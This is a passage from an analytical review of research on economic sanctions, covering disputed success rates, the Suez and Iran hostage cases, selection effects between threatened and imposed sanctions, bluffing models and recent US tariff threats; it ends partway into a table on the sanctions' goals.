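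Several of the supposed concessions had been planned before the pressure began or were later found to be incomplete. In June 1965 the United States began releasing food aid to India in small instalments to make it invest more in farming, and India did invest more. But India's food minister had already told the American agriculture secretary in July 1964 that India planned to do so. Taiwan dismantled one reprocessing facility in 1977 under American pressure, but went on reprocessing nuclear fuel in a larger secret one. By 1988, when a spy exposed the work, Taiwan had enough plutonium for at least ten weapons.

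The five remaining successes are mostly small. The Soviet Union released six British prisoners, Canada dropped a plan to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, and El Salvador agreed not to free three people convicted of murdering Americans. South Korea gave up a plant that could have produced bomb material, and Nepal agreed to consult India on defence after India partly closed the border. Pape has doubts about some of these too. He finds no evidence that the Soviet or Salvadoran government had wanted to do otherwise, and he thinks Nepal's crisis was mainly a domestic one about democracy.

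Five successes in 115 cases is just over 4 percent. Pape also argues that 30 of the 115 don't belong in the count: 10 are economic disruption in wartime, 15 are trade disputes or embargoes on strategic goods, and 5 are double entries. Removing them leaves 5 successes in 85 cases, or 6 percent, which rises to 9 percent if the three unclear cases count as successes.

Restoring the six trade disputes makes little difference to the result. Two of them ended badly for the sender, so the total rises only from 5 successes to 9 in 115 cases, or 8 percent. Counting all 18 force cases as successes for sanctions would matter far more, raising the total from 5 to 23, or 20 percent.

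But Pape's recount could only lower the number of successes, because he re-examined the 40 claimed successes and not the 75 claimed failures. Jentleson (2000), in *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts*, regards wrongly recorded failures as the bigger problem. Sanctions may do their part while the rest of the sender's strategy fails, or they may fail because the sender made avoidable mistakes in using them. Jentleson accepts some of Pape's criticisms more readily than others, and notes that many outcomes have several causes, each of which might have been sufficient.

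### Suez and the Iran hostages

British and French troops landed in Egypt on 5 November 1956. The next day the United States refused Britain the dollar credits it needed to buy oil, and Britain and France accepted a ceasefire. In early December they agreed to withdraw completely. Hufbauer and colleagues count the withdrawal as a success for American sanctions. Supporters of that reading cite the memoirs of Harold Macmillan, then Britain's finance minister. He wrote that the United States had sold pounds to weaken the currency and had threatened to veto a loan from the International Monetary Fund. He also recalled telling the cabinet that Britain had lost $280 million of its reserves in a week.

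Pape credits Soviet threats instead. On 5 November Moscow sent London an ultimatum that hinted at a rocket attack. This alarmed President Eisenhower, who demanded a ceasefire by midnight on the 6th. According to British Treasury records, Britain lost $85 million of its reserves that week, and American holdings of sterling fell by only $11 million between the end of September and the end of the year. On 7 November the prime minister, Anthony Eden, sent Eisenhower a secret telegram that attributed the decision to the danger of a major war and did not mention money.

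The records discredit Macmillan's figures. The telegram is weaker evidence, because Eden had little reason to dwell on economic pressure when writing to the man who had applied it. The verdict also depends on which concession needs explaining. The Soviet ultimatum is a good explanation for the ceasefire, which followed within a day. But Pape accepts that the United States blocked British access to IMF funds later in November to speed up the withdrawal of the remaining forces. Financial pressure was therefore the more recent influence on the December agreement, and probably contributed to it.

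The two sides disagree less about the facts in the Iranian case. In November 1979 students seized the US embassy in Tehran with the Iranian government's support. The United States embargoed Iranian oil and froze $11–12 billion of Iranian assets, and Iran released the hostages in January 1981. Hufbauer and colleagues say the freeze played an important role in ending the crisis, while Pape calls the outcome successful Iranian coercion of the United States. Washington returned $11.1 billion, stopped American firms from pursuing claims worth $3–4 billion, and froze the deposed shah's American assets until Iran could seek them in court.

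These readings measure the outcome from different starting points. Compared with the day before the students stormed the embassy, the United States had gained nothing and Iran had gained something. Compared with the middle of the crisis, both sides gave something up, and much of what Washington gave up was money it held only because of the freeze. The TIES category of negotiated settlement fits this outcome better than "success" or "no concession". The freeze almost certainly contributed to the bargain by giving Washington something to offer, but it did not make Iran back down.

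### Sole cause or contribution

Kimberly Ann Elliott replied to Pape in 1998 that he had mischaracterised the book's aim. She and her co-authors had asked whether and how sanctions contributed to the outcomes that senders wanted, not whether sanctions caused them. Pape defended his original findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). In the 2007 edition, Hufbauer and colleagues keep Elliott's position that a success does not require sanctions to have determined the outcome. They also keep some of the verdicts that Pape attacked, including that the United States used food and economic aid "to great effect" against Egypt and India in the 1960s.

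Elliott's reply is strongest for cases that combined sanctions with force. Pape allows that the British blockade may have modestly weakened Germany's military capability in the First World War, but calls it a failure as a sanction because it did not make the government sue for peace. Elliott's standard is looser, because the book set out to find modest contributions to a positive outcome. Pape had already argued in 1997 that people recommend sanctions mainly as an alternative to force, and that a case in which sanctions helped an army can't show that they would have worked without one. Elliott is right about whether sanctions contributed, and Pape is right about whether they would have worked alone. The 34 percent rate was never an estimate of what sanctions do alone, although officials and scholars often treated it as one.

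If Pape has the facts right, sanctions contributed nothing in some cases, and the reply does not justify counting those cases as successes. For example, Hufbauer and colleagues counted the League of Nations' pressure on Greece in 1925 as a success, but the League discussed sanctions and chose a naval demonstration instead. It therefore helps to separate Pape's exclusions that depend on definitions from those that depend on evidence.

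The disagreement over the six trade cases is mainly about definition. Both sides exclude ordinary commercial disputes, but they differ over whether a dispute about seized foreign property is one. In the six military defeats, they agree on whether an army won but not on whether helping it win counts as a success for sanctions. The disagreement over Poland is also about definition. The United States demanded an end to martial law, freedom for political prisoners and movement towards democracy. By 1986 Poland had done the first two but still banned anti-communist politics. Pape calls these concessions trivial, but a scale with a score for partly achieved goals can reasonably count them. Including Iran, about 14 of the 35 rejections depend mainly on definition.

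The other 21 or so cases depend on evidence about what the target did and what its leaders feared. Pape's evidence is strong on India and Taiwan but weaker on Yugoslavia in 1921. Britain called for League sanctions on 7 November, four powers agreed on the 9th that Italy should restore Albania's frontiers, and Yugoslavia agreed on the 14th to pull its troops out of Albania. Pape's rule requires a statement from the target's leaders when economic and military threats come so close together. He quotes none but still credits the military threat, so by his own standard the case looks indeterminate.

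The evidence behind Hufbauer and colleagues' scores is also open to criticism. Jentleson describes it as very limited, often selective and drawn mostly from secondary sources. Judging how much sanctions contributed to a concession requires knowing why the government changed its mind, and few of the histories they relied on could draw on records of the decision.

### Cost and alternatives

Pape and Elliott debate what sanctions achieved, whereas Baldwin, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* (winter 1999–2000), asks what a government needs to know to choose a policy. Besides the success rate of sanctions, it needs to know what it would lose by imposing them, and what it would gain and lose by using diplomacy, force or any other option. Suppose an invasion would give Belmark a 70 percent chance of freeing Arden's prisoners but kill thousands of people, while an aid cut would give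 it a 20 percent chance with almost no losses. Belmark might sensibly choose the aid cut.

Baldwin criticises Pape for concluding directly from a success rate below 5 percent that sanctions are not a reliable alternative to force. Sanctions can be justified even at a very low success rate if every other option is worse. Baldwin also notes that estimates of how often states win the wars they start run from 40 to 72 percent, and that these usually ignore the losses and expense of winning. In August 1990 the United States could have forced Iraq out of Kuwait with nuclear weapons, but the consequences would have been unacceptable, whereas sanctions could begin on the day of the invasion.

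Baldwin would also judge success on five dimensions: how far the sanctions achieved their goals, what they cost the sender, what they cost a target that refused to comply, how much the sender had at stake, and how much the target had at stake. A small contribution to a difficult and important goal can then be worth more than complete success on a minor one. Baldwin objects to Pape's exclusion of trade disputes, arguing that it removes the cases in which economic pressure is most likely to work.

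Pape objects that under this approach a sanction can hardly fail, because burdening the target counts as partial success. Baldwin answers with the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that someone who buys a bullet and makes an enemy buy an expensive bulletproof vest has achieved something, even though the enemy is unhurt. Sanctions can achieve this kind of result, but it is not a concession. Jentleson agrees that researchers should compare sanctions with the alternatives, but warns that poor alternatives don't make sanctions effective. Governments can slip into using sanctions by default, and sanctions can leave the sender worse off by strengthening the target's will, harming civilians, straining alliances or damaging the sender's own economy.

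Baldwin's framework is the right one for a government deciding what to do. But estimates of how likely a target is to concede should keep cost and difficulty separate from the outcome, because a single score combining them would hide how often targets gave way.

### Changes between editions

Another criticism concerns how Hufbauer and colleagues revised the data in their book. Van Bergeijk and Siddiquee (2015), in *Bias and methodological change in economic sanction reconsidered*, compared the 1990 and 2007 editions and found that the later one tended to inflate the scores of individual cases, turning failures into successes even where the evidence was unconvincing. They add that the Peterson Institute, which published the book, did not report these changes transparently.

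The published version, *Biased Sanctions* (van Bergeijk and Siddiquee, 2016), concludes that the changes make a finding of success more likely. It uses a probit analysis, a regression that estimates how features of a case affect the probability of an outcome. The results were biased upward for modest policy changes, the duration of sanctions and their cost to the target. They were biased downward for regime change, attempts to impair a target's military power, companion policies such as covert action, and the cost to the sender.

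These details are less settled than the general finding. *Reconsidering economic sanctions reconsidered* (Siddiquee and van Bergeijk, 2012), an earlier working paper, found a bias towards positive results for regime change and military impairment, while the later published version found the opposite. Both versions found an upward bias for modest goals, so any claim that such goals succeed more often also needs checking against the 1990 data.

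The recoding did not raise the overall success rate either. The 2007 edition records 46 successes in 138 observations for 1914 to 1989, or 33 percent, slightly below the 1990 edition's 35 percent. If Hufbauer and colleagues did raise the scores of old cases, the entries they added for the same years must have included enough failures to offset the increase. The recoding has therefore probably done more damage to studies that use the dataset to explain why some sanctions work than to the overall rate.

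Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, had already questioned the explanations drawn from the 1990 data. He reanalysed the data with ordered logit, a regression method for outcomes that fall into ranked categories, and added three hypotheses from other research. He concluded that problems in the original analysis significantly affected its policy recommendations. Other critics objected to multiplying the two scores. They argued that an outcome used to estimate what sanctions contribute should not already include a scholar's opinion of that contribution.

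Hufbauer and colleagues responded in 2007 by running separate regressions on the policy result, the contribution of sanctions and the combined score. The predictors differed between measures. For instance, whether the goal was modest helped to predict the contribution and the combined score but not the policy result. The regressions accounted for at most about a quarter of the difference between successes and failures. In *Could the literature on the economic determinants of sanctions be biased?*, van Bergeijk, Demena and colleagues note that more than three decades of such research have produced no consensus on the effects of trade links, prior relations and duration.

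### The missing comparison group

Most of this argument concerns cases in which a sender threatened or used sanctions. The success rate in those cases can't measure the effect of sanctions, because it doesn't show how often similar targets conceded when nobody sanctioned them. Suppose targets concede in 34 of 100 sanctioned disputes. Sanctions produced four of those concessions if 30 would have happened anyway, but 29 if only five would have.

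The contribution score and Pape's search for a more credible explanation both substitute for this missing figure. Each requires a scholar to judge how a case would have gone without sanctions, and scholars who know the same history disagree, as they do over Suez.

A simple comparison of sanctioned and unsanctioned disputes can mislead, because senders don't choose at random where to use sanctions. Suppose Belmark has 200 disputes, half of them minor and half serious. Without sanctions, targets concede in 40 percent of the minor disputes and 5 percent of the serious ones. Sanctions raise both rates by ten percentage points. Belmark settles most minor disputes through diplomacy and uses sanctions mainly in serious ones.

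| Type of dispute | Concessions with sanctions | Concessions without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10 of 20 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Serious | 12 of 80 (15%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| All | 22 of 100 (22%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

Sanctions helped in both minor and serious disputes. But their success rate in a dataset of sanctions would be 22 percent, and comparing that with the 33 percent for unsanctioned disputes would wrongly suggest that they backfire. The correct comparison is within each type of dispute. Without sanctions, the same 100 targets would have made 12 concessions, eight in minor disputes and four in serious ones, so sanctions produced ten of the 22. The success rate could also make sanctions look more effective than they were, if Belmark used them mainly where it expected an easy win.

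Regressions on the data of Hufbauer and colleagues may show that some sanctions did better than others, but not that sanctions did better than nothing, because every episode in the data involves sanctions. Baldwin lists several groups of cases that researchers could study instead, including every attempt by one state to influence another, by any means, and every case in which a government seriously considered such an attempt. These groups would include the unsanctioned disputes that the main datasets lack, but they are much harder to compile, because a government that considers sanctions and drops the idea may leave no public trace.

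In 1997, T. Clifton Morgan, who later helped compile TIES, and Valerie Schwebach studied a set of international crises instead of a list of sanctions. Pape cites their conclusion that relative military strength affects the outcome of a dispute but sanctions generally matter little. Baldwin objects that they chose crises in which war was threatened or unusually likely, where economic pressure has the least chance of working. Their result may therefore hold for such crises but be weak evidence about a dispute over a prisoner or a trade rule.

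Petrescu's study of deterrence estimates a 9 to 12 percent fall in the likelihood of a new conflict, but this is an effect on future wars, not on concessions in the original dispute.

Even with a good comparison group, researchers have to decide what "no sanctions" means. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, some critics of the American grain embargo said the United States should have done nothing. Baldwin points out that doing nothing would have meant going ahead with a sale of 25 million tons, the largest Soviet grain deal on record. A government that doesn't impose sanctions might keep trading, protest through its ambassador, offer a reward or send troops. The measured effect of sanctions depends on which of these a researcher compares them with.

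## Threatened sanctions and imposed sanctions

The TIES dataset includes threats because a list of imposed sanctions misses disputes in which the target gave way to a warning. Several theorists argue that economic pressure works best in these disputes, so a success rate based on imposed sanctions understates how often it succeeds. The reasoning is sound, but the usual evidence for it is weaker than it looks because researchers have often divided the number of successful threats by the wrong total.

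### Why willing targets should yield early

*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) gives the standard version of the argument. Sanctions cost both sides money. A target that would rather concede than bear the cost does best to do so before sanctions start, and a sender that would rather tolerate the target's policy than pay for sanctions does best never to threaten them. If each government knew exactly what the other wanted, and they could agree to any compromise, every threat would succeed without being carried out.

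Senders do carry out threats, so each model of the process drops one of these assumptions. In Drezner's earlier model, both sides expect more disputes, and the target resists because conceding now would weaken it in the next one. Alastair Smith, and separately Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers, assume that the sender can't tell how much the target cares about its policy. Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou assume that the target is just as unsure about the sender. All of these models predict that the targets most open to pressure settle early, and that imposed sanctions fall mainly on governments that sanctions can't move.

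A sender that mainly wants to punish the target or please voters at home gains little from a threat it never carries out. If many disputes end in a concession before any sanctions are imposed, that supports the bargaining account.

The selection effect is easiest to see when the sanction has a fixed strength. Suppose Belmark has disputes with 100 states and threatens each of them with the same trade ban. Forty of the states value the trade more than the disputed policy, and the other 60 would never give way. Belmark imposes the ban on every state that refuses. It therefore wins 40 disputes, however many of those 40 states believe the threat. Those that believe it yield at once, and the rest yield when the ban begins.

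| Willing targets that believe the threat | Concessions to the threat | Bans imposed | Concessions after the ban | Success rate of imposed bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 10 | 14% |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 30 | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 40% |

A researcher who studied only the imposed bans would estimate a success rate anywhere from 0 to 40 percent, depending on how many targets believed the threat, even though the ban itself was equally effective throughout. The bias is greatest when threats are most believable. Threats don't necessarily succeed more often than bans. When only ten targets believe the warning, threats succeed 10 percent of the time and bans 33 percent, although the early concessions still lower the measured rate for bans from its true 40 percent.

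### Drezner's 195 American disputes

Testing the theory requires a reliable record of threats, which is hard to find in security disputes because both governments often want secrecy. The target may want to hide that it gave in, and the sender may want to avoid embarrassing an ally. The 1990 dataset by Hufbauer and colleagues has only five cases that ended at the threat stage, and it codes four of them as complete successes. For Russia's disputes in the 1990s, they listed five cases with a 40 percent success rate. Drezner's list for the same years, which includes threats, has 39 cases and a 59 percent success rate.

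Drezner instead studied American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules. US law sets out formal steps for threatening sanctions in these areas, so the threats are documented. The trade cases come from Section 301, the law under which Washington retaliates against foreign trade practices it considers unfair. The labour cases concern the withdrawal of low tariffs from developing countries. Drezner took the records from earlier studies, which count a concession as significant only if the target carried out its promise, rather than merely passing a law.

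| Subject of dispute | Success where the US only threatened | Success where the US imposed sanctions | Success of all threats at the threat stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) | 40 of 86 (47%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| Environmental rules | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) | 35 of 76 (46%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) | 90 of 195 (46%) |

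Drezner compares the first two columns of results, and the gap between 67 and 42 percent is the best-known evidence that threats outperform imposed sanctions. But the comparison would favour threats even without a selection effect. Suppose each target has a one-in-five chance of conceding at each stage. Belmark makes 100 threats and wins 20 concessions. It then imposes sanctions on 40 of the 80 targets that refused, and eight of those concede. The success rate is 20 percent at both stages. But threats appear to succeed a third of the time if we count only the 60 cases that never led to sanctions, because that group includes all 20 successful threats and leaves out 40 of the 80 failed ones.

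The last column corrects this by dividing by every threat, including those the United States went on to carry out. The success rate at the threat stage drops from 67 to 46 percent, only slightly above the 42 percent for imposed sanctions. Trade and labour disputes still fit the theory, though together they include only 22 imposed sanctions. In environmental disputes, imposed sanctions succeeded more often than threats. According to Drezner, Elizabeth DeSombre, who collected the environmental cases, explains that many targets gave way within days of the sanctions, once they realised that Washington was not bluffing. This resembles the invented case in which few targets believe the warning.

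Drezner's evidence is stronger on when concessions happen. Of the 115 disputes that ended in a significant concession, 90 did so before any sanction took effect, so a list of imposed sanctions would have missed 78 percent of the successes. These are all economic and regulatory disputes, which Pape and others regard as easier to win than security disputes. Drezner replies that harder disputes would have a lower success rate both before and after sanctions take effect, but that the share of successes at each stage would not change. That is plausible if threats are equally believable in both kinds of dispute, but his data can't show whether they are.

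### Threats and sanctions in TIES

TIES covers security as well as trade disputes, and many more senders. With negotiated settlements included, 262 of its 576 successes came at the threat stage and 314 after imposition. The success rate is 46 percent for the 567 threat-only cases and 37 percent for the 845 cases of imposed sanctions. Threats again have the higher rate, but it is inflated because the 567 cases exclude every threat that failed and led to sanctions.

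The success rate at the threat stage should be calculated over all cases with a recorded threat. Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, report that 74.6 percent of the 1,412 cases had one, or about 1,053. Senders carried out roughly 486 of those threats and imposed about 359 other sanctions without a recorded warning. The success rate at the threat stage is 262 out of 1,053, or 25 percent, well below the 37 percent for imposed sanctions.

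| Calculation | Threat stage | After imposition |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-only cases as the denominator for threats | 262 of 567 (46%) | 314 of 845 (37%) |
| All recorded threats as the denominator | 262 of about 1,053 (25%) | 314 of 845 (37%) |
| Morgan and Kobayashi's count, without settlements | 134 of 625 (21%) | 93 of 285 (33%) |

The last row comes from *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021), which followed 625 threats from one stage to the next. The target conceded in 134 cases before sanctions began. Senders imposed sanctions in 285 of the remaining 491, and 93 of those targets then conceded. This count has the advantage of leaving out cases with no known outcome, which the other rows treat as failures and which might be more common at one stage than the other. It also leaves out sanctions without a recorded threat, so both rates describe the same set of disputes. Its weakness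 is a strict definition of success, which counts a settlement at the threat stage as a failed threat.

On these figures, threats in TIES as a whole succeeded about one time in four or five and imposed sanctions about one time in three, contrary to the common finding that threats succeed more often. But 134 of the 227 concessions that Morgan and Kobayashi count, or 59 percent, came at the threat stage, before sanctions had caused losses on either side. Senders that made threats, and in some cases went on to impose sanctions, won a concession in 36 percent of the disputes.

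Targets conceded more often after sanctions were imposed than after they were only threatened, though the reverse should hold if the targets readiest to concede do so at the threat stage. One explanation is that targets didn't believe the threats, as in the environmental disputes. Another is that senders choose which threats to carry out. Morgan and Kobayashi find that senders were more likely to impose sanctions when they expected the target to suffer heavy costs, so imposed sanctions may include an unusually large share of the cases likely to succeed. That would offset the loss of targets that concede early, and comparing the two success rates can't separate the two effects.

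### What the list of threats includes

The 25 percent rate also depends on which threats the coders included. It covers disputes over both market access and security, and trade was the sole subject of nearly half of all TIES cases. Morgan and Kobayashi estimate that when sanctions would have cost the sender little, threats over most issues succeeded about 23 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent for threats meant to stop military action, settle a territorial dispute or end arms supplies to others.

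The 71 cases from the American campaign for exemptions from the International Criminal Court affect the success rate of threats less than their number suggests. Morgan and colleagues don't report how those cases ended, but excluding them would put the rate between 19 percent, if all had succeeded at the threat stage, and 27 percent, if all had failed.

The rule that a threat lapses after a year of silence probably lowers the success rate. If Arden gave in to the fifth in a series of warnings issued thirteen months apart, TIES would record four failed threats and one success, although a historian might describe a single campaign that worked. A target that complied quietly, without press coverage, could also end up among the cases with no known outcome, which count as failures in the 25 percent figure. The low bar for what counts as a threat also lowers the rate, because a warning from a single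 legislator who can't impose sanctions is a poor test of economic pressure.

Private or unreported threats could move the success rate either way. Morgan and Kobayashi think senders probably also gave such a warning in the 359 cases with no recorded threat. If so, all 359 warnings failed, and the success rate of threats falls to 262 out of 1,412, or 19 percent. But the dataset would also omit private warnings that succeeded, because coders would have found neither a public threat nor a sanction. Drezner adds two groups that no list contains. Some targets drop a plan because they expect sanctions that nobody has mentioned, and omitting these cases makes economic pressure look weaker than it is. The lists also overstate the strength of economic pressure by leaving out senders who consider a threat but decide against it because they expect it to fail.

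A few examples from high politics suggest that threats can also succeed outside trade disputes. In 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration linked a trade agreement with the Soviet Union to a promise from Mikhail Gorbachev not to intervene militarily in Lithuania. In early 2001 the United States threatened to withdraw aid from Yugoslavia, and Drezner credits that threat with the arrest of the former president Slobodan Milošević. Drezner selected these cases as successes, so they do not show how often such threats work.

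### Cost, uncertainty and public commitment

Walentek and colleagues tested three explanations of why some threats work. A threat might succeed because the sanctions would hurt the target, because the target knows the sender well enough to judge whether it is serious, or because the sender's leaders would suffer politically at home if they backed down, which is called an audience cost. They took expected costs from TIES and measured audience costs by the sender's democracy score, assuming that voters punish leaders who make empty threats.

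To estimate how well the target knew the sender, they built a network of the world's formal alliances and counted the steps between the two states. Direct allies are one step apart, while two states that share an ally but are not allied with each other are two steps apart. They assumed that governments closer together in the network understand each other better.

The expected cost to the target was the clearest predictor of whether a threat succeeded. When that cost rose by one level, such as from minor to major, the odds of success rose almost sixfold. Neither alliance distance nor democracy by itself predicted whether threats succeeded, but both helped predict how well threats did compared with imposed sanctions. Between direct allies, the odds of success were an estimated half as high for imposed sanctions as for threats. At an alliance distance of two steps the estimated odds were nearly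 equal, and at three steps they were about one and a half times as high for imposed sanctions. Threats also did better than imposed sanctions when the sender scored above about 6 on a 0-to-10 democracy scale, and worse when it scored lower.

The odds that a threat would succeed roughly doubled with each one-level rise in how committed the sender had appeared in its earlier cases. This fits Timothy Peterson's finding that targets concede more to senders with a record of standing by their threats.

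These results share the denominator problem in Drezner's comparison. Walentek and colleagues estimate the success of threats from 280 cases that ended at the threat stage, so they leave out the threats that failed and led to sanctions. Their model compares cases where the target conceded with cases where the sender dropped the matter. It is useful for telling those two outcomes apart, but it overstates the chance that a new threat will succeed. Alliances are also an indirect measure of uncertainty. Walentek and colleagues note that close allies may do better with threats because they can exchange private warnings through diplomats, not because they are less uncertain about each other.

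Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, avoided this problem by counting a threat as a failure if the sender went on to impose sanctions. They ran a regression for every possible combination of 18 factors that earlier studies had linked to success, 262,143 in all. This should reveal which factors matter only when certain others are included. They used the older edition of TIES, with 664 threats and 510 imposed sanctions between 1971 and 2000.

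Besides severe costs to the target, only the involvement of an international institution reliably raised the chance of success at both stages. Several other factors mattered at one stage or changed direction between the two:

| Factor | Success of threats | Success of imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| International institution involved | Higher, reliably | Higher, reliably |
| Rewards offered alongside the pressure | Higher, less reliably | No clear pattern |
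| United States as sender | Higher, less reliably | No clear pattern |
| Restrictions on exports to the target | Lower, less reliably | No clear pattern |
| Financial sanctions, including aid cuts | Lower, less reliably | Higher, less reliably |
| Several issues in dispute | Lower, less reliably | Higher, less reliably |
| Target depends on trade with the sender | No clear pattern | Higher, less reliably |

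Bapat and colleagues suggest that selection explains the result for rewards. If an offer of aid persuades the more willing targets to settle at the threat stage, those that refuse and face sanctions are unusually stubborn. Rewards would then appear to do nothing for imposed sanctions even though they had worked earlier. For the same reason, a factor that predicts the success of imposed sanctions may not predict the success of threats. The regressions find patterns but don't test the reasons for them.

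The evidence is less consistent on whether threats work better on important issues. Bapat and colleagues find that threats succeeded more often on salient issues, a category that includes human rights as well as military disputes. Morgan and Kobayashi use a narrower list of security issues and a longer period, and find the opposite.

### Do targets and senders bluff?

A sender bluffs when it threatens sanctions it doesn't intend to impose, and a target bluffs when it refuses a demand it would accept once sanctions began. In the TIES data, 305 of about 1,053 threats (29 percent) led neither to a recorded success nor to sanctions. That is an upper limit on the share of threats that were sender bluffs. The actual share is probably lower, because the 305 include threats with no known outcome and sincere threats whose makers later changed their minds.

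Morgan and Miers modeled how the two kinds of bluff interact, in work they presented in 1999 and never published. The target is either weak, meaning it would give in soon after sanctions began, or tough, meaning it never would. The sender can't tell which. If every weak target yielded to the threat, any target that refused would be tough, and the sender would not impose sanctions. But then a weak target could refuse without being sanctioned. So some weak targets refuse, and the sender imposes sanctions often enough to make refusing risky.

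Suppose the journalist's release is worth 9 to Belmark, a short ban would cost it 1, and a long ban would cost it 2. Belmark gains 8 if the target is weak and gives way after a short ban, and loses 2 if the target is tough and never gives way. It breaks even when one in five of the targets that refuse its threat is weak, since one gain of 8 equals four losses of 2. In the model, weak targets refuse just often enough to produce that ratio. With 60 weak and 40 tough targets, 50 yield to the threat and ten bluff, so ten of the 50 that refuse would give way to sanctions. With 80 weak and 20 tough, 75 yield and five bluff, so the share is again one in five, or five of the 25 that refuse.

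Imposed sanctions therefore succeed 20 percent of the time in both cases, although threats succeed 50 percent of the time in one and 75 percent in the other. In this model, the success rate of imposed sanctions depends on what the sender has at stake and what sanctions cost it, so the rate doesn't indicate how many targets are open to pressure.

In the model, the sender imposes sanctions on a refusing target with probability V / (V + C), where V is the value of the disputed policy to a weak target and C is the cost of a short sanction to that target. If V is 6 and C is 4, the probability is 60 percent. If C doubles to 8, it falls to 43 percent, because a smaller risk of a more painful sanction is enough to discourage bluffing. The model therefore predicts that senders carry out severe threats less often than mild ones.

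Morgan and Kobayashi tested this and five other predictions on TIES and found little support for the model. Contrary to the model, senders carried out threats more often when they expected the target's costs to be high. The model also implies that threats should succeed more often when the issue matters greatly to the sender, but threats over security succeeded less often. As the model predicts, threats that would have been costly for the sender to carry out succeeded less often than less costly ones, about 8 percent of the time compared with 23 percent, but the effect lost statistical significance once they controlled for other factors. The results changed little when they excluded trade disputes, counted settlements as successes, or corrected for selection.

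The data are a weak test of some of these predictions. TIES coders rated the expected cost to the sender as minor in almost every case. The average in Walentek and colleagues' summary is 1.056 on a scale from 1 to 3, so at most 49 of 875 cases could have been rated higher. The coders also judged costs from press reports, which may differ from what governments believed at the time. The finding about costs to the target is more robust because those ratings vary more.

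Morgan and Kobayashi conclude that the model misrepresents how sanctions cause harm. Governments restrict trade through laws that firms may obey, evade or break, and firms on both sides then look for other customers and suppliers. Cancelling $3 million of annual trade may therefore impose a one-off adjustment cost rather than a $3 million loss every year. A target might rationally prefer yielding to a threat over suffering any sanctions, yet refuse to yield once firms had adjusted, because a concession would no longer save it anything. Such a target might still resist the threat at first, gambling that the sender would enforce its sanctions poorly.

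This would explain why threats matter even if neither side is bluffing in the way the model describes. An earlier study by Valentin Krustev and Morgan found that targets that give in to imposed sanctions usually do so within months, which fits the idea of a short period of adjustment. But Morgan and Kobayashi suggest the explanation as a direction for research and have not tested it. Walentek and colleagues point out that senders often soften their sanctions after businesses at home complain, so a target may also wait to see whether the costs shrink.

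### American tariff threats since 2025

Donald Trump has made a long series of public threats in his second presidency, many of which would qualify for TIES because they linked a tariff to a change in the target's policy. The most careful count, by Bloomberg Economics, ends in January 2026. Treasury & Risk's *Trump Carries Out One in Four Tariff Threats* (2026) reports that Trump followed through on about a quarter of the threats in that count. South China Morning Post's *Taco Trump tally* adds that about 43 percent had either been withdrawn or not yet taken effect. The remaining threats, roughly a third, fit neither description.

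This is a lower rate of follow-through than in TIES, where senders carried out about 46 percent of recorded threats. But the figures aren't strictly comparable, because Bloomberg made its count while some disputes were still under way. The count also doesn't measure what the targets conceded. Trump withdrew some threats while declaring a win, so a threat he didn't carry out could be a success, an empty threat or something in between.

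In January 2026, Trump announced immediate tariffs on countries that traded with Iran, but did not follow up. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *When Is a Tariff Threat Not a Tariff Threat?* finds it unclear whether Iran or its trading partners changed their behaviour in response. That month Trump also threatened European states with tariffs over Greenland, then withdrew the threat within weeks. Even when Trump carries out a threat, exceptions can weaken it. According to CSIS's *The Emperor’s Wardrobe Malfunction*, the tariffs on Brazil have so many exceptions that they will have little effect.

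Announced agreements are a poor measure of concessions too. In 2025 the White House adviser Peter Navarro said that ninety deals in ninety days were possible. Council on Foreign Relations' *A Year After Liberation Day, Experts Review the Costs of Trump’s Tariffs* counts two at the ninety-day mark, although the remaining tariffs were still at their highest level since 1933. The administration later announced more than 20 deals that year. In *Before You Read the China Deal, Check the 2025 Trumpian Trade Deals* (2026), the trade economist Richard Baldwin (not the David Baldwin who debated Pape) found that most of the signatories took a smaller share of US exports in July 2026 than a year earlier.

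That is a demanding test, since a government can keep its promises and still buy less for other reasons. But there is also direct evidence that some of the deals had little substance. In *Trump’s Vaunted ‘Trade Deals’ Are Much Less than Meet the Eye*, Lincicome (2026) found that several promised deals were never finished. The agreements with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar consisted of White House fact sheets listing non-binding investment pledges of $4 trillion, almost twice the three countries' combined annual output. In Drezner's data, a concession is significant only if the target carries out its promise, so such pledges would not qualify. TIES coders might record them as partial concessions or settlements, so the success rate of the tariff threats would depend heavily on the coding rule.

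The legal basis of the threats has also changed since the Bloomberg count. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the global tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. *Trump's New Tariffs* (Froman, 2026) reports that the administration has rebuilt most of them under other laws, which give them a firmer legal basis but take longer to use. A threat under these laws may be more believable in the end, but it gives the target more time to wait before responding.

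## Modest goals and major goals

Morgan and Kobayashi estimated that threats over security disputes succeeded about half as often as threats over other issues. In the 2007 edition of their study, Hufbauer and colleagues similarly found that sanctions in general succeeded in 51 percent of episodes with a modest goal, such as freeing a prisoner, and in 30 percent of episodes with a major one, such as a change of government.

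The usual explanation is that a target gives way when defying a demand would hurt it more than complying. Sanctions make defiance hurt more, while the demand largely determines how much compliance hurts. If losing Belmark's aid would hurt Arden's rulers more than freeing a journalist, they free the journalist. If Belmark instead demands an election that the rulers expect to lose, complying would mean losing their power, their income and perhaps their safety. Belmark may not give any aid that matters as much to them.

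### Five kinds of goal

Hufbauer and colleagues sort episodes into five categories by the sender's central aim.

| Goal | What the sender wants | Example | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
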